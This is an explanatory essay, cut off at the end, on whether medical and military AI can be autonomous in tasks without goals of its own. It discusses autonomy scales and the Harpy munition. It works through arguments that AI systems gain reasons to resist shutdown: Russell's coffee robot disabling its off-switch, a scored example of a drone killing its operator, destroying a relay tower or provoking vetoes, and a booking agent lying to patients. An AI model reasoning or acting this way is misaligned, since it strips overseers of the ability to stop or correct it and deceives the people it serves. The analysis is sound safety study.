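# Whether medical and military AI can be given autonomy over tasks without goals of its own

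## The question and the systems it is asked about

A medical or military AI system has autonomy when it can carry out an assigned task without a person acting at each step. Hospitals use autonomous systems to sort X-ray images and answer patients' calls. Armed forces use them to find targets and to keep a drone on its attack when the radio link fails. Both also want an assurance that these systems will never pursue aims of their own against the people in charge. The claim that they can have both autonomy and this assurance depends on several assumptions about what tasks are, how developers train AI systems and how well people can supervise them.

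A system's operators are the people or institutions entitled to direct, stop or correct it, such as a clinician, a hospital or a commander. Task autonomy means carrying out an assigned task without human action at each step, while goal autonomy means choosing or changing the aims that tasks serve. Hospitals and armies most fear an independent strategic goal, meaning an aim that no operator assigned, that a system holds across tasks, and that it would pursue even against its operators.

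### Four systems

In breast screening, software analyses mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and rates how suspicious each exam looks. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* describes one such product, Transpara, which searches the four standard views for tiny calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions and scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100. The highest region score determines a score from 1 to 10 for the whole exam. Calibration puts roughly a tenth of exams at each score, and *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* classes scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, so about 70% of exams should fall in that range. For those exams, the software can replace one of the two radiologists who would otherwise read them.

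A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area before it strikes. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) explains that with many models, a person watches through the onboard camera and decides when and what to hit. Others search for targets on their own, and the usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks air-defence radars. According to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), the crew programs the Harpy on the ground, and it flies to a preset area and orbits there, comparing the radar signals it picks up with a stored database of known air-defence systems. If it finds a match, it dives. The manufacturer, IAI, advertises the weapon as fully autonomous in its brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), and says on its product page that a crew can launch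 it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* cites the military analyst Paul Scharre for the contrast with homing missiles, which a person directs and which then have only a short flight in which to find their target.

The Harpy therefore counts as an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines the term in nearly the same words. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes the directive's definition as the most commonly cited, though no definition is universally accepted.

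The mammogram software and the Harpy are both fixed-function systems, with one type of input and a small, preset range of outputs or actions. The software scores images, and the munition receives radar signals and either keeps circling or dives. An AI agent, today usually built on a language model, has a much wider range because it plans and takes many actions with tools to reach a stated result.

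Consider an agent that looks after a patient who has gone home after surgery. It messages her, asks about symptoms, reminds her to take her medicines, collects readings from a device she wears, books her appointments and hands her over to a nurse when something looks wrong. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) includes all of these among the functions of patient-facing agents, and some are already on the market: Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reported that Amazon's system can now manage routine inbound calls independently and complete several tasks in one conversation. Continuous follow-up is less mature. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), which proposes a system of several cooperating agents for the purpose, holds that its predecessors never reached deployment in that setting despite impressive results on diagnostic benchmarks.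 (Its writers have a rival system to promote, so the verdict is not a neutral one.)

The military counterpart is an agent that reads intelligence, matches aircraft and munitions to targets, and proposes a sequence of strikes to a commander. The closest public programme is Agent Network, which the US Department of War announced in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department states that the network does not select or strike targets itself. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes agents that recommend courses of action, with "predictive targeting" among the first uses. An agent that planned a sequence of strikes would go slightly beyond those descriptions.

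### Where the behaviour comes from

Mammogram software is a classifier, a program that sorts or grades its inputs. Developers train it on large archives of exams from screening programmes, each labelled with the radiologist's assessment, rather than writing a description of what a tumour looks like. The software is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Through training, the early layers come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and the deeper layers to combinations of them.

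During training, the network produces a probability of cancer for an exam, a formula computes a penalty by comparing that probability with the label, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If an exam does show cancer, the penalty is about 1.6 for an output of 0.2 and about 0.1 for an output of 0.9. Developers repeat these steps over a very large number of images.

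A classifier's "objective" is a training score, which belongs to the training procedure. The finished product only computes a number for each new exam. The decision about what counts as suspicious lies partly outside the classifier, in the cut-off that separates a suspicious score from a harmless one. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* points out that the effectiveness of such software depends on this cut-off.

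According to published accounts, the Harpy needs no training of this kind. Engineers write a controller, a set of rules that link sensor readings to the aircraft's actions, and the objective is a programmed condition: if the signal matches an entry in the database, dive. Someone with access to the code could read the condition directly, but outsiders have to rely on makers and the trade press. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that secrecy forces some educated guesswork about any recent military system. It also describes a weapon that combines the two methods, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker trained its target recognition on more than 800,000 image frames. The missile identifies targets with a learned classifier, whereas the Harpy uses a stored list of radar signatures.

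Neither method works for some tasks, such as air combat, where nobody can label the correct manoeuvre for every instant or write rules for every situation. In reinforcement learning, designers instead build a simulator and a rule that assigns points to events, such as plus one for hitting the opponent and minus one for losing the aircraft. The system begins with more or less random manoeuvres. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that choices that led to more points become more likely. Over many rounds, it searches for the policy (a rule from situations to actions) with the highest expected total. The resulting tactics may be ones that no engineer thought of.

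The German firm Helsing used reinforcement learning for Centaur, software that has flown a Gripen fighter against a second, piloted Gripen. Wood and colleagues note that a human supervised on board, and they quote the company's claim that the software can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. The objective is again a training score, but it is based on the results of whole sequences of actions rather than on single answers, as it is for a classifier.

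Language models combine several of these techniques. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how they are trained. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a network over weeks or months. For text, the network basically learns to predict what comes next. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which scores answers using human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

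Developers turn such a model into an agent by adding software called scaffolding, which connects it to tools such as a calendar, a patient database or a web browser. The model receives the instruction and a record of everything so far, and generates text that specifies the next step. The scaffolding executes the step and adds the outcome to the record, and the process repeats. In an example from Amazon, a patient calls to say she wants to see her doctor after work next week. The agent confirms who she is, checks her insurance, compares her availability with the doctor's and books the appointment while she is on the line. If she raises a medical concern, it transfers the call to staff.

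Systems based on language models appeal to developers, who do not have to foresee every path through the conversation. *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025) found that follow-up forms for the ten most common cancers differ by disease, stage and patient and are full of conditional jumps and nested questions. Older methods would need complex rule sets or large labelled datasets to handle these forms. A system based on a language model can do without them, although the study also documents where such models fall short.

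An agent's objective is a written instruction in ordinary language, such as "keep this patient on her treatment plan" or "disable the air defences in this sector". It is separate from the training scores that shaped the model. The instruction changes from task to task, and any operator can read it. Any tendencies that training produced stay in the weights from one task to the next, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

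### Why institutions want autonomy, and what they fear

In medicine, the main pressure for autonomy is a shortage of clinicians' time. About 2.3 million women were diagnosed with breast cancer in 2022, and *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* links the growth of screening to heavier workloads for radiologists, diagnostic fatigue and inconsistent readings. Kayser cites a 2025 survey in which patients in US metropolitan areas waited an average of 23.5 days for a routine physical with a family doctor, 16% longer than in 2009. An Amazon clinician she quotes blames both a shortage of doctors and the low-value work that fills their days. A system that needs a clinician at every step would save them little time.

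Armed forces care more about speed. In *How the military is using AI in war*, retired US admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the US military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with a human still in the loop. On missile defence, a security analyst told the network that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive within a few hours, no human team can decide in real time which to intercept and with what. Jamming also matters, because a remotely piloted drone is useless once the enemy cuts its radio link. Wood and colleagues describe Ukrainian firms that sell modules to complete an attack after the operator has lost contact.

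The same absence of a person at each step makes a contrary goal alarming. Ordinary malfunctions can already be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which language models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. But a classifier that misses a tumour is not working against the radiologist, who can correct the error if they spot it. The report warns that a system with goals that conflict with its operators' intentions might provide false information, conceal what it has done or resist being shut down. Each of these would make the system harder to correct.

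The most extreme risk is what the report calls loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment that offers the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The dispute over independent goals is mostly about propensity, since a hospital or army that connects an agent to patient records or strike planning has already given it some of the opportunity.

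### The claim in five premises

Spelled out, the claim that AI can have autonomy over tasks without goals of its own comes to this:

1. Doing a task differs from choosing a goal. A system can have extensive task autonomy and no goal autonomy at all.
2. A task alone gives a system no reason to resist its operators. Nothing in "find the tumour" or "find the radar" calls for opposing the person who wants to stop the search.
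3. Training yields the assigned aim and no other.
4. Design can keep a system to that aim, through limits on what it can do and through features that make it accept being stopped or corrected.
5. People and rules can enforce the limit once the system is in use.

The claim that medical and military AI can be given autonomy over tasks without goals of its own depends first on whether doing a task differs from choosing a goal. If the two were the same, the claim would be incoherent and untestable. If they differ, the AI could still develop unwanted aims, either as a means of completing the task or as a by-product of training. If neither ever happened, designers and supervisors would only have to deal with errors and misuse. The more often either happens, the more the claim depends on design and, where design falls short, on the clinicians, commanders and regulators who oversee the system.

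One answer does not have to cover every system. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another, and the same is presumably true of reassurances. A premise that holds for a munition with a stored list of radar signatures may be false for an agent with a dozen tools and a week to work. Some systems also don't fit clearly into either of the two groups. The uncrewed combat aircraft now in development are weapons with a defined role, but Wood and colleagues expect that advanced versions could receive a broad goal and plan their own attack.

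## Carrying out a task and choosing a goal

Researchers on software agents distinguished doing a task from choosing a goal decades before anyone built agents on language models. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi called the first executive autonomy and the second motivational autonomy. A system with executive autonomy decides how to reach a goal that someone else gave it. A system with motivational autonomy has its own goals and adopts other people's only to serve its own. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) summarises the principle that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal will serve others it already has.

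A nurse who covers a colleague's shift has her own reason for doing it. She may want the money or owe a favour, and she could refuse if that reason went away. Mammogram software has no reason of its own for reading a scan and no ability to refuse.

The distinction supports the reassuring argument that even a weapon nobody can recall after launch has at most executive autonomy, because people set its goal, limited where it could operate and decided to launch it. This is right about the Harpy, because its makers and crew have specified its goal completely. It is less clearly right about an agent told only to "defeat their air defences", because the person who gave that order has set only part of the goal.

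In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) instead argue that an autonomous system has several top-level goals (goals that do not derive from any other) and can select which to pursue. This is their explanation for why people regard a dog as autonomous but not a chess computer. The computer constantly selects among sub-goals, but they all depend on winning the game, and it never selects whether to play. On their account, the origin of the top-level goals is irrelevant. Someone who decides between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision even though neither option is new. Covrigaru and Lindsay also argue that a deterministic system never has wholly new goals, since each one either comes from outside or arises as a sub-goal of another.

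By Covrigaru and Lindsay's definition, how much goal autonomy a system has can depend on how completely its operators wrote its instructions. Suppose a clinic gives one agent forty discharged patients to look after, makes each recovery a separate goal and supplies no rule for ranking them. When two patients need attention at once, the agent has to put one first, so it has some goal autonomy even though a clinician assigned all forty goals. If the clinic adds the rule "most urgent symptoms first", the same selection becomes a calculation that serves a single goal.

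### The rungs between a procedure and an aim

A lot of work lies between following a fixed procedure and choosing a goal, and the two-way split leaves it out. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) divides this work into stages. Its scheme, adapted from earlier scales, is written for supply chains but transfers easily to other fields. As autonomy rises, the system takes over execution, then task formation (working out which actions to take), then goal decomposition (breaking the goal into sub-goals), and then goal interpretation. A human owns the goal at every level of the scheme, so choosing a goal would be a further level above goal interpretation.

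| Rung | What the system settles | What the instruction still settles |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The output for each input, by a preset procedure | The procedure and the result |
| Task formation | Which actions to take, and in what order | The sub-goals and the result |
| Goal decomposition | Which sub-goals will add up to the result | What counts as success |
| Goal interpretation | What counts as success, within the meaning of the words | The general direction |
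| Goal choice | Which aim to pursue at all | Nothing |

"Find tumours in this scan" belongs on the bottom rung, since mammogram software performs the same computation on every image.

The order "Strike radars in this box until 14:00" also belongs on the bottom rung if the system is a Harpy. No person picks the particular radar or the moment of the dive, but the munition can only select targets from a class that people listed in advance. In the terms of *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), the box and the deadline are invariant goals, which must hold throughout, and the strike is a transient goal, which is finished once the system reaches it. A group of drones that divided the box among themselves would be on the second rung. The rungs do not measure danger, since even the bottom one includes armed munitions.

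"Keep this patient well" sets a much higher-level goal. The agent has to break it down into medicines, wound care, appointments and so on, and the job has no end. Covrigaru and Lindsay illustrate the difference with washing-up. A mother asks her child to do the dishes in the sink, and the goal ends when the dishes are clean. A butler tells a new maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cabinets, and that goal comes back every time someone eats. Covrigaru and Lindsay call the first kind of goal achievable and the second homeostatic, and they count homeostatic goals among the features that make a system look autonomous. The agent also has to interpret "well". A stronger painkiller might let the patient sleep but leave her drowsy all day, and the instruction doesn't settle whether sleep or alertness matters more.

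An agent ordered to "defeat their air defences" must both break the order into subtasks and interpret it. It could plan to destroy the radars, jam them, deceive their crews or send aircraft around them. The same order could come from a commander who needs a safe corridor for one night or from one who wants the whole network gone for the rest of the war.

Covrigaru and Lindsay's formal definition of a goal, which they take from the computer scientist Allen Newell, shows where the instruction stops determining what happens. A goal is a pair G = {s_c, S_f}. Here s_c is the current state of affairs and S_f is a set of final states, any of which would complete the job, and s_c is not yet in S_f. Two goals are equivalent if their sets of final states are identical. On the rungs of task formation and goal decomposition, the system picks a route into S_f and the set itself stays the same. On the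 rung of interpretation, the words fit several sets. One contains the states in which every radar is wreckage, and another contains those in which no radar transmitted between two and three in the morning. By the equivalence rule these are different goals. A system that settles on one of them has chosen a goal, though from a short list that the commander's words left open. (Homeostatic goals do not fit the definition neatly, as Covrigaru and Lindsay admit, because the patient may be well already.)

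So the instruction no longer determines the actions once the system forms its own tasks, or the aim once the system interprets the goal. Interpreting a goal still differs from having one's own, because an interpretation can be wrong. If the commander only wanted a corridor, a plan to destroy the whole network was a mistake, and pointing this out should be enough to change the plan. For a system with its own aim, what the commander meant would only be a fact to work around.

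*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) blurs the difference between carrying out a task and choosing a goal. The top level of its scale of goal complexity covers agents that can both interpret underspecified objectives and generate their own goal structures without limit. Combining these abilities makes sense in a measure of capability, since both are difficult, but a hospital that needs the first may want a guarantee against the second. Trumpler and colleagues draw the distinction too sharply. They state that humans own the goal at every level, which stipulates who is responsible but does not guarantee how a system will behave. Their own framework allows goals to emerge inside the system during execution, as intermediate objectives.

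Commanders can also decide for themselves how a goal is interpreted by writing it out in numbers. Elands, Huizing and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, propose controlling military systems with a goal function, which combines several weighted goals into one value for each possible outcome. In an invented case, the two goals are silencing the radars and sparing civilians, and the value is a weighted sum. Bombing scores 0.9 on the first goal and 0.4 on the second, while jamming scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, bombing scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, jamming scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. In the TNO proposal, the commander sets the weights and so decides what "defeat" means. An agent that receives only the sentence has to make the same trade-off itself, and its operators may never see how it did so.

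### Three tests of independence

If the ladder has no sharp break, another test might separate a system that works for its operators from one that works for itself. The literature contains at least three candidates.

The oldest test is who originated the goal. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, uses it to separate two kinds of worry about AI. The first is about a superintelligence whose "self-generated goals and interests diverge radically from those of humankind". The second is about systems such as self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and medical assistants, which are autonomous only in the milder sense that people have ceded control to them within some domain. The argument that weapons have at most executive autonomy relies on the same test.

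A newer approach asks how much the user takes part. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, and they illustrate all five with the same model, the same tools and the same request, for a study of how generative AI has affected the US economy:

1. As an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent offers help such as search queries.
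2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over any of the others.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential step.
5. As an observer, the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

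Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. An agent that can only call a calculator might run all day without supervision, while a much more capable one might have to ask before every step. They propose measuring the level by running an agent on a task with no help and, if it scores below a set threshold, adding user involvement one level at a time until it passes.

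In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) proposes a third test, which is whether anyone still has the authority to revoke what the agent may do. The paper is purely theoretical, and its single author works at an AI company, Wyrde AI. It defines a mandate as a record of what an agent may do on someone's behalf, which that person created and can withdraw. An agent is delegated if it has a mandate and autonomous if it doesn't, regardless of where its goals came from or who owns the hardware. A self-driving car is delegated as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent whose builder gave it a goal but kept no authority over it is autonomous from the start. Even a thermostat has a minimal mandate, the temperature someone set, although Dias Ferreira calls it a delegated system because it is too simple to be an agent.

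These tests give different results for a munition like the Harpy that has lost its radio link. By the first test it has no independence, because its goal came from people. The second test puts it at the top of the scale or beyond, because nobody takes part in what it does next and nobody can switch it off, as a person still can at Feng and colleagues' highest level. By the third test it is still delegated, because the commander is still entitled to call off the attack, even though the weapon can't receive the order.

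The tests also give different results for a follow-up agent that has acquired the aim of keeping patients' satisfaction scores high but asks a nurse to approve every message. By the second test, its autonomy is low. By the third, its autonomy is delegated, because the hospital can withdraw its mandate at any time. Only the first test detects the stray aim. The nurse might also miss it, because each message would be friendly and might leave out something the patient did not want to hear.

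The tests disagree because they measure different things. User involvement measures task autonomy, so Feng and colleagues can vary it from one to five without changing the request. The mandate test concerns what the agent is entitled to do. Dias Ferreira treats an act outside the agent's authority as a violation that doesn't change the agent's classification, so an agent that ignored an order to stop would still count as delegated. The origin test comes closest to identifying an independent strategic goal, but it is too broad by itself because it would also include a harmless quirk that nobody assigned and that the system would drop on request. Hospitals and armies need to know both where an aim came from and what the system does when someone tries to stop it to get the assurance they want.

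Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. A hospital could use such a certificate to decide how much staff time to set aside for the agent, but the certificate would be poor evidence that the agent has no aims of its own. Feng and colleagues themselves ask how developers could stop a misaligned agent from gradually persuading inattentive approvers to allow risky actions.

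Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The autonomy scale has six levels, from none to full, and is based on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. Surgical robots and weapons have their own scales. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its environment, which depends on how much it can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on the physical world. Goal complexity runs from a single aim that the agent pursues directly to the unbounded level described above. Generality is the range of domains in which the agent can work.

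The Harpy and an agent that plans strikes for a commander differ greatly on these dimensions. The Harpy has minimal goal complexity but needs no human input once launched. The planning agent has to balance and sequence many sub-goals, but it depends on the commander to act. Their efficacy scores could still be the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give 3 out of 5 both to constrained impact in the physical world, which would fit the Harpy's narrow repertoire, and to intermediate impact through human intermediaries. A warhead arguably deserves a higher score, and they do call the scores rough guides that need sector-specific analysis.

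The separate dimensions are useful because they show that the Harpy and the planning agent need different safeguards, and that "autonomous" conveys little on its own. But the scores don't depend on whose goal the agent is pursuing, except at the top level of goal complexity.

### Two meanings of "strategic"

Armed forces use "strategic" for the highest level of decision, where governments settle what a war is for, and "tactical" for the conduct of particular fights. Elands and colleagues use "strategic" in this sense. In their proposal, a government and its military authorities specify a mission's strategic goals and the rules of engagement, which limit the use of force. The commander turns these into a goal function. The system then calculates the best course of action and explains it to the commander, who can approve or veto it. Elands and colleagues insist that the system must never be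 able to change the goal function.

In the phrase "independent strategic goal", "strategic" means that an aim persists from one task to the next, even if the aim itself is trivial. A booking agent could, for example, acquire the aim of ending calls quickly. If the clinic asked it to slow down, it might start telling patients that fewer appointments were free than really were, because that shortens the call. This aim would not be strategic in the military sense, but nobody assigned it, and the agent would pursue it in every call and deceive people to keep doing so.

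Software can also plan a whole campaign without any such aim. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe planning software that works at three levels, with broad goals at the strategic level, intermediate sub-goals at the tactical level and actions at the operational level. Software can work at all three on someone else's behalf, much as a chess computer plans many moves ahead in a game that someone has set it to play.

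Policies that confuse the two meanings will fail to address the problem they are meant to solve. A ban on AI in war planning or hospital budgeting would do nothing about the booking agent. Proving that a planning system had no aims of its own would not make its plans wise. An army might still have good reasons to keep such a system away from decisions about war aims, since a bad campaign plan can be disastrous even when the planner does exactly what the commander asked.

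### Whether machines have goals at all

Some researchers would say that this discussion attributes to machines something they cannot have. Sifakis argues that an agent with properties such as responsibility has to act intentionally, be accountable, understand the norms that apply to it and bear the consequences of its actions. He writes that humans meet these conditions and current AI systems do not. Relatedly, Elands and colleagues dislike the term "autonomy" because people wrongly take it to mean that such systems determine their own ethical goals, when manufacturers, owners and operators assign those goals.

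Wheeler requires even more of an autonomous agent. He begins with three features that the philosopher Margaret Boden associated with autonomy: an agent's past experience shapes the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, those mechanisms emerge within the agent rather than from outside design, and the agent can reflect on and modify them. Machines can have all three to some degree, but for Wheeler a fully autonomous agent must also arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of evidence. This raises the questions of what makes a plan the agent's own and whether having one requires consciousness. If only a being with a life-plan can have goals, today's software has none, and the fear of machines with contrary aims rests on a confusion.

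The usual reply is that safety requires only a behavioural notion of a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a robot can cross a room and do complex things there without having beliefs like a person's. Feng and colleagues concede that artificial agents may be incapable of true intention, and use "intention" to mean whatever prompts an action. Sifakis himself defines a goal as a property of an agent's behaviour that the agent must achieve while interacting with its environment. This definition does not mention a mind, so he can consistently say that a machine has goals but never acts intentionally.

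In behavioural terms, a system has a goal to the extent that it keeps bringing about the same outcome when circumstances change. People can test this. If the clinic's phone line is busy and the follow-up agent books the appointment online, that is evidence that its goal is to get the appointment. Testers can also check whether the agent works around its operators, for example by having a nurse cancel the appointment. If the agent books it again, the hospital has a problem, whether or not the agent has intentions or an inner life.

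One complaint about this behavioural notion of a goal is that it is too broad. By this definition, even a thermostat has a goal, and Covrigaru and Lindsay find it hard to say whether a worm is searching for food or just wandering until it bumps into some. They conclude that autonomy is "in the eye of the beholder", a property of how people describe a system. This breadth matters little for safety, because a thermostat has one way of pursuing its goal and cannot find another. The denial that machines have intentions is still relevant to questions of blame, since a court cannot hold a munition responsible even if it has a goal in the behavioural sense.

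A more serious difficulty is that behaviour seldom identifies a single goal. If a follow-up agent's patients recover well, the agent may be aiming for their recovery, for normal readings from the devices they wear, or for the approval of the nurses who check its work. All three aims could produce the same messages for months, until a sensor slips and the readings no longer reflect the patient's condition. An engineer can settle such a question about the Harpy by reading its programmed condition. Mammogram software may respond to the wrong features of an image, but the error can only affect the score it produces. An agent can act on a mistaken aim in many ways. Its operators can read the instruction they gave it, but they have to infer from its behaviour whether it is following that instruction.

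## Whether a task alone gives a system reasons to resist its operators

If a system chooses its actions only by how much they help its task, it may do better by preventing its operators from interrupting it, even if they set the task themselves. Finding a tumour or a radar does not in itself require resistance, but the system will find nothing more if someone stops the search halfway.

Researchers call staying switched on an instrumental goal, meaning a sub-goal useful for many different ends. Gaining access to data, money or computing power is another. In the sense used here, a system has a "reason" to resist if resisting makes success more likely, whether or not it fears being switched off.

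### From fetching coffee to disabling the switch

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) says that even a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, and would copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so letting someone turn it off would score very low against its goal of playing chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but he expects them only where designers have not explicitly counteracted them.

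*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the argument more carefully. An agent whose final goal extends into the future has an instrumental reason to survive, because its later actions can help achieve that goal. It also has a reason to keep the goal unchanged, because it would stop working toward the original goal if given a new one. This second reason matters to operators who want to correct a system rather than stop it. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" and compares instrumental goals to filing a tax return. Few people have an urge to file one, but doing so prevents trouble that would interfere with almost everything else they want.

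The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. He wrote in Scientific American that the robot would want to preserve itself because it can't fetch coffee if it's dead, not because the wish is innate or people added it. In lecture slides, he concludes that the robot must disable its off-switch.

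The argument has four premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how much they help to complete its task.
2. It is more likely to complete the task if it keeps running and keeps its access.
3. Someone may stop it before it finishes, and it can do something to make that less likely.
4. Doing so costs the task less than the expected loss from an interruption.

If all four conditions are true, the system will act against the interruption. None of them gives it an independent strategic goal, and the task can be as small as getting a cup of coffee.

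Russell has also described a toy problem that satisfies all four premises, in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee, and it has a button that switches off a human. Because the human has some chance, however small, of switching off the robot, the robot's best policy is to press the button.

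The conclusion depends largely on the fourth premise. Suppose the coffee is worth V points, the chance of an interruption is p, and preventing it reduces the score by c points. The robot's expected score is (1 − p)V if it doesn't resist and V − c if it does, so resisting is better only when pV is greater than c. In Russell's problem, pressing the button loses no points, so any chance of an interruption makes resisting better. But suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred, and pressing the button delays the coffee, which loses 0.02 points. The robot would then lose 0.02 points to save an expected 0.01, so the best policy is not to press the button.

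Russell is right about the problem he defined. How far his argument applies to hospitals and armies depends on how often a system there could resist its operators, and how easily.

### The Air Force drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a summit in London a story that seemed to show this happening in a weapon. In his story, a drone was being trained to find surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator approved or refused each strike. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes his explanation that the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so when the operator refused some strikes, it killed the operator. The trainers then penalised the drone for killing the operator. According to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*, it next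 started destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's refusals.

None of this happened, although the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the summit, had described it in its published highlights as a simulated test (quoted in Willison, 2023). Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces how the account spread online until the society added a notice to its website on 2 June. According to the notice, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* also carried the correction and quoted Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment". He added that the Air Force would not need to run it to realise the outcome was plausible.

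The story is therefore not evidence of how any real or simulated drone behaves. Hamilton's remark about plausibility is an opinion, but readers can check it by working through the points.

### The drone's score under three rules

In an example with invented numbers, a drone can reach ten missile sites, and its operator vetoes strikes on three of them. One scoring rule gives the drone a point for each site it destroys. A second also deducts 50 points for harming the operator. A third keeps that penalty, gives a point for each veto the drone obeys, and gives nothing for striking a vetoed site.

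| What the drone does | Points for sites only | With a penalty for harming the operator | With a point for each obeyed veto as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys all three vetoes | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Ignores the vetoes and strikes all ten sites | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Kills the operator before any veto, then strikes all ten | 10 | −40 | −40 |
| Destroys the tower before any veto, then strikes all ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |

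Under the first rule, the drone loses three points by obeying. But it would score no better by killing the operator than by ignoring the vetoes, so the story makes sense only if a veto physically locks the weapon and the lock opens when the operator falls silent. If the drone instead needed a "yes" before each strike, as Hamilton's account suggests, killing the operator would leave it with no points.

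The penalty in the second rule protects the operator but not the tower, so the drone in Hamilton's story attacks the tower. Even the operator is protected only while the penalty is larger than the number of points the drone would gain by killing them. In a campaign against 200 sites with 60 vetoes, an obedient drone would score 140, while one that killed the operator at the start would score 200 − 50 = 150.

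Under the third rule, the drone scores the same whether it obeys the operator or destroys the tower. If one strike in five misses, obeying scores higher. Seven strikes then yield 5.6 points on average and three obeyed vetoes add 3, for a total of 8.6, while silencing the operator and striking all ten sites yields an average of 8. But ten vetoes would be worth 10 points, so the drone now does best by provoking refusals, perhaps by making every target look like a civilian building.

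The scores show which actions would be rewarded, but not whether a drone would learn them. A drone that learns by trial and error in a simulator can discover the attack on the tower only if the simulator contains a tower that missiles can destroy and the drone happens to destroy it during training. A drone that plans ahead could find the same move without having tried it, if its model of the world includes the tower and what it is for.

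### The theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced examples like these with a mathematical proof. Its model has a finite number of states, actions that move an agent between states, and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total.

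Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the highest total the agent can achieve from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent cannot change. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

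Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays off and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states can pick the one with the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so this agent's power is 2/3.

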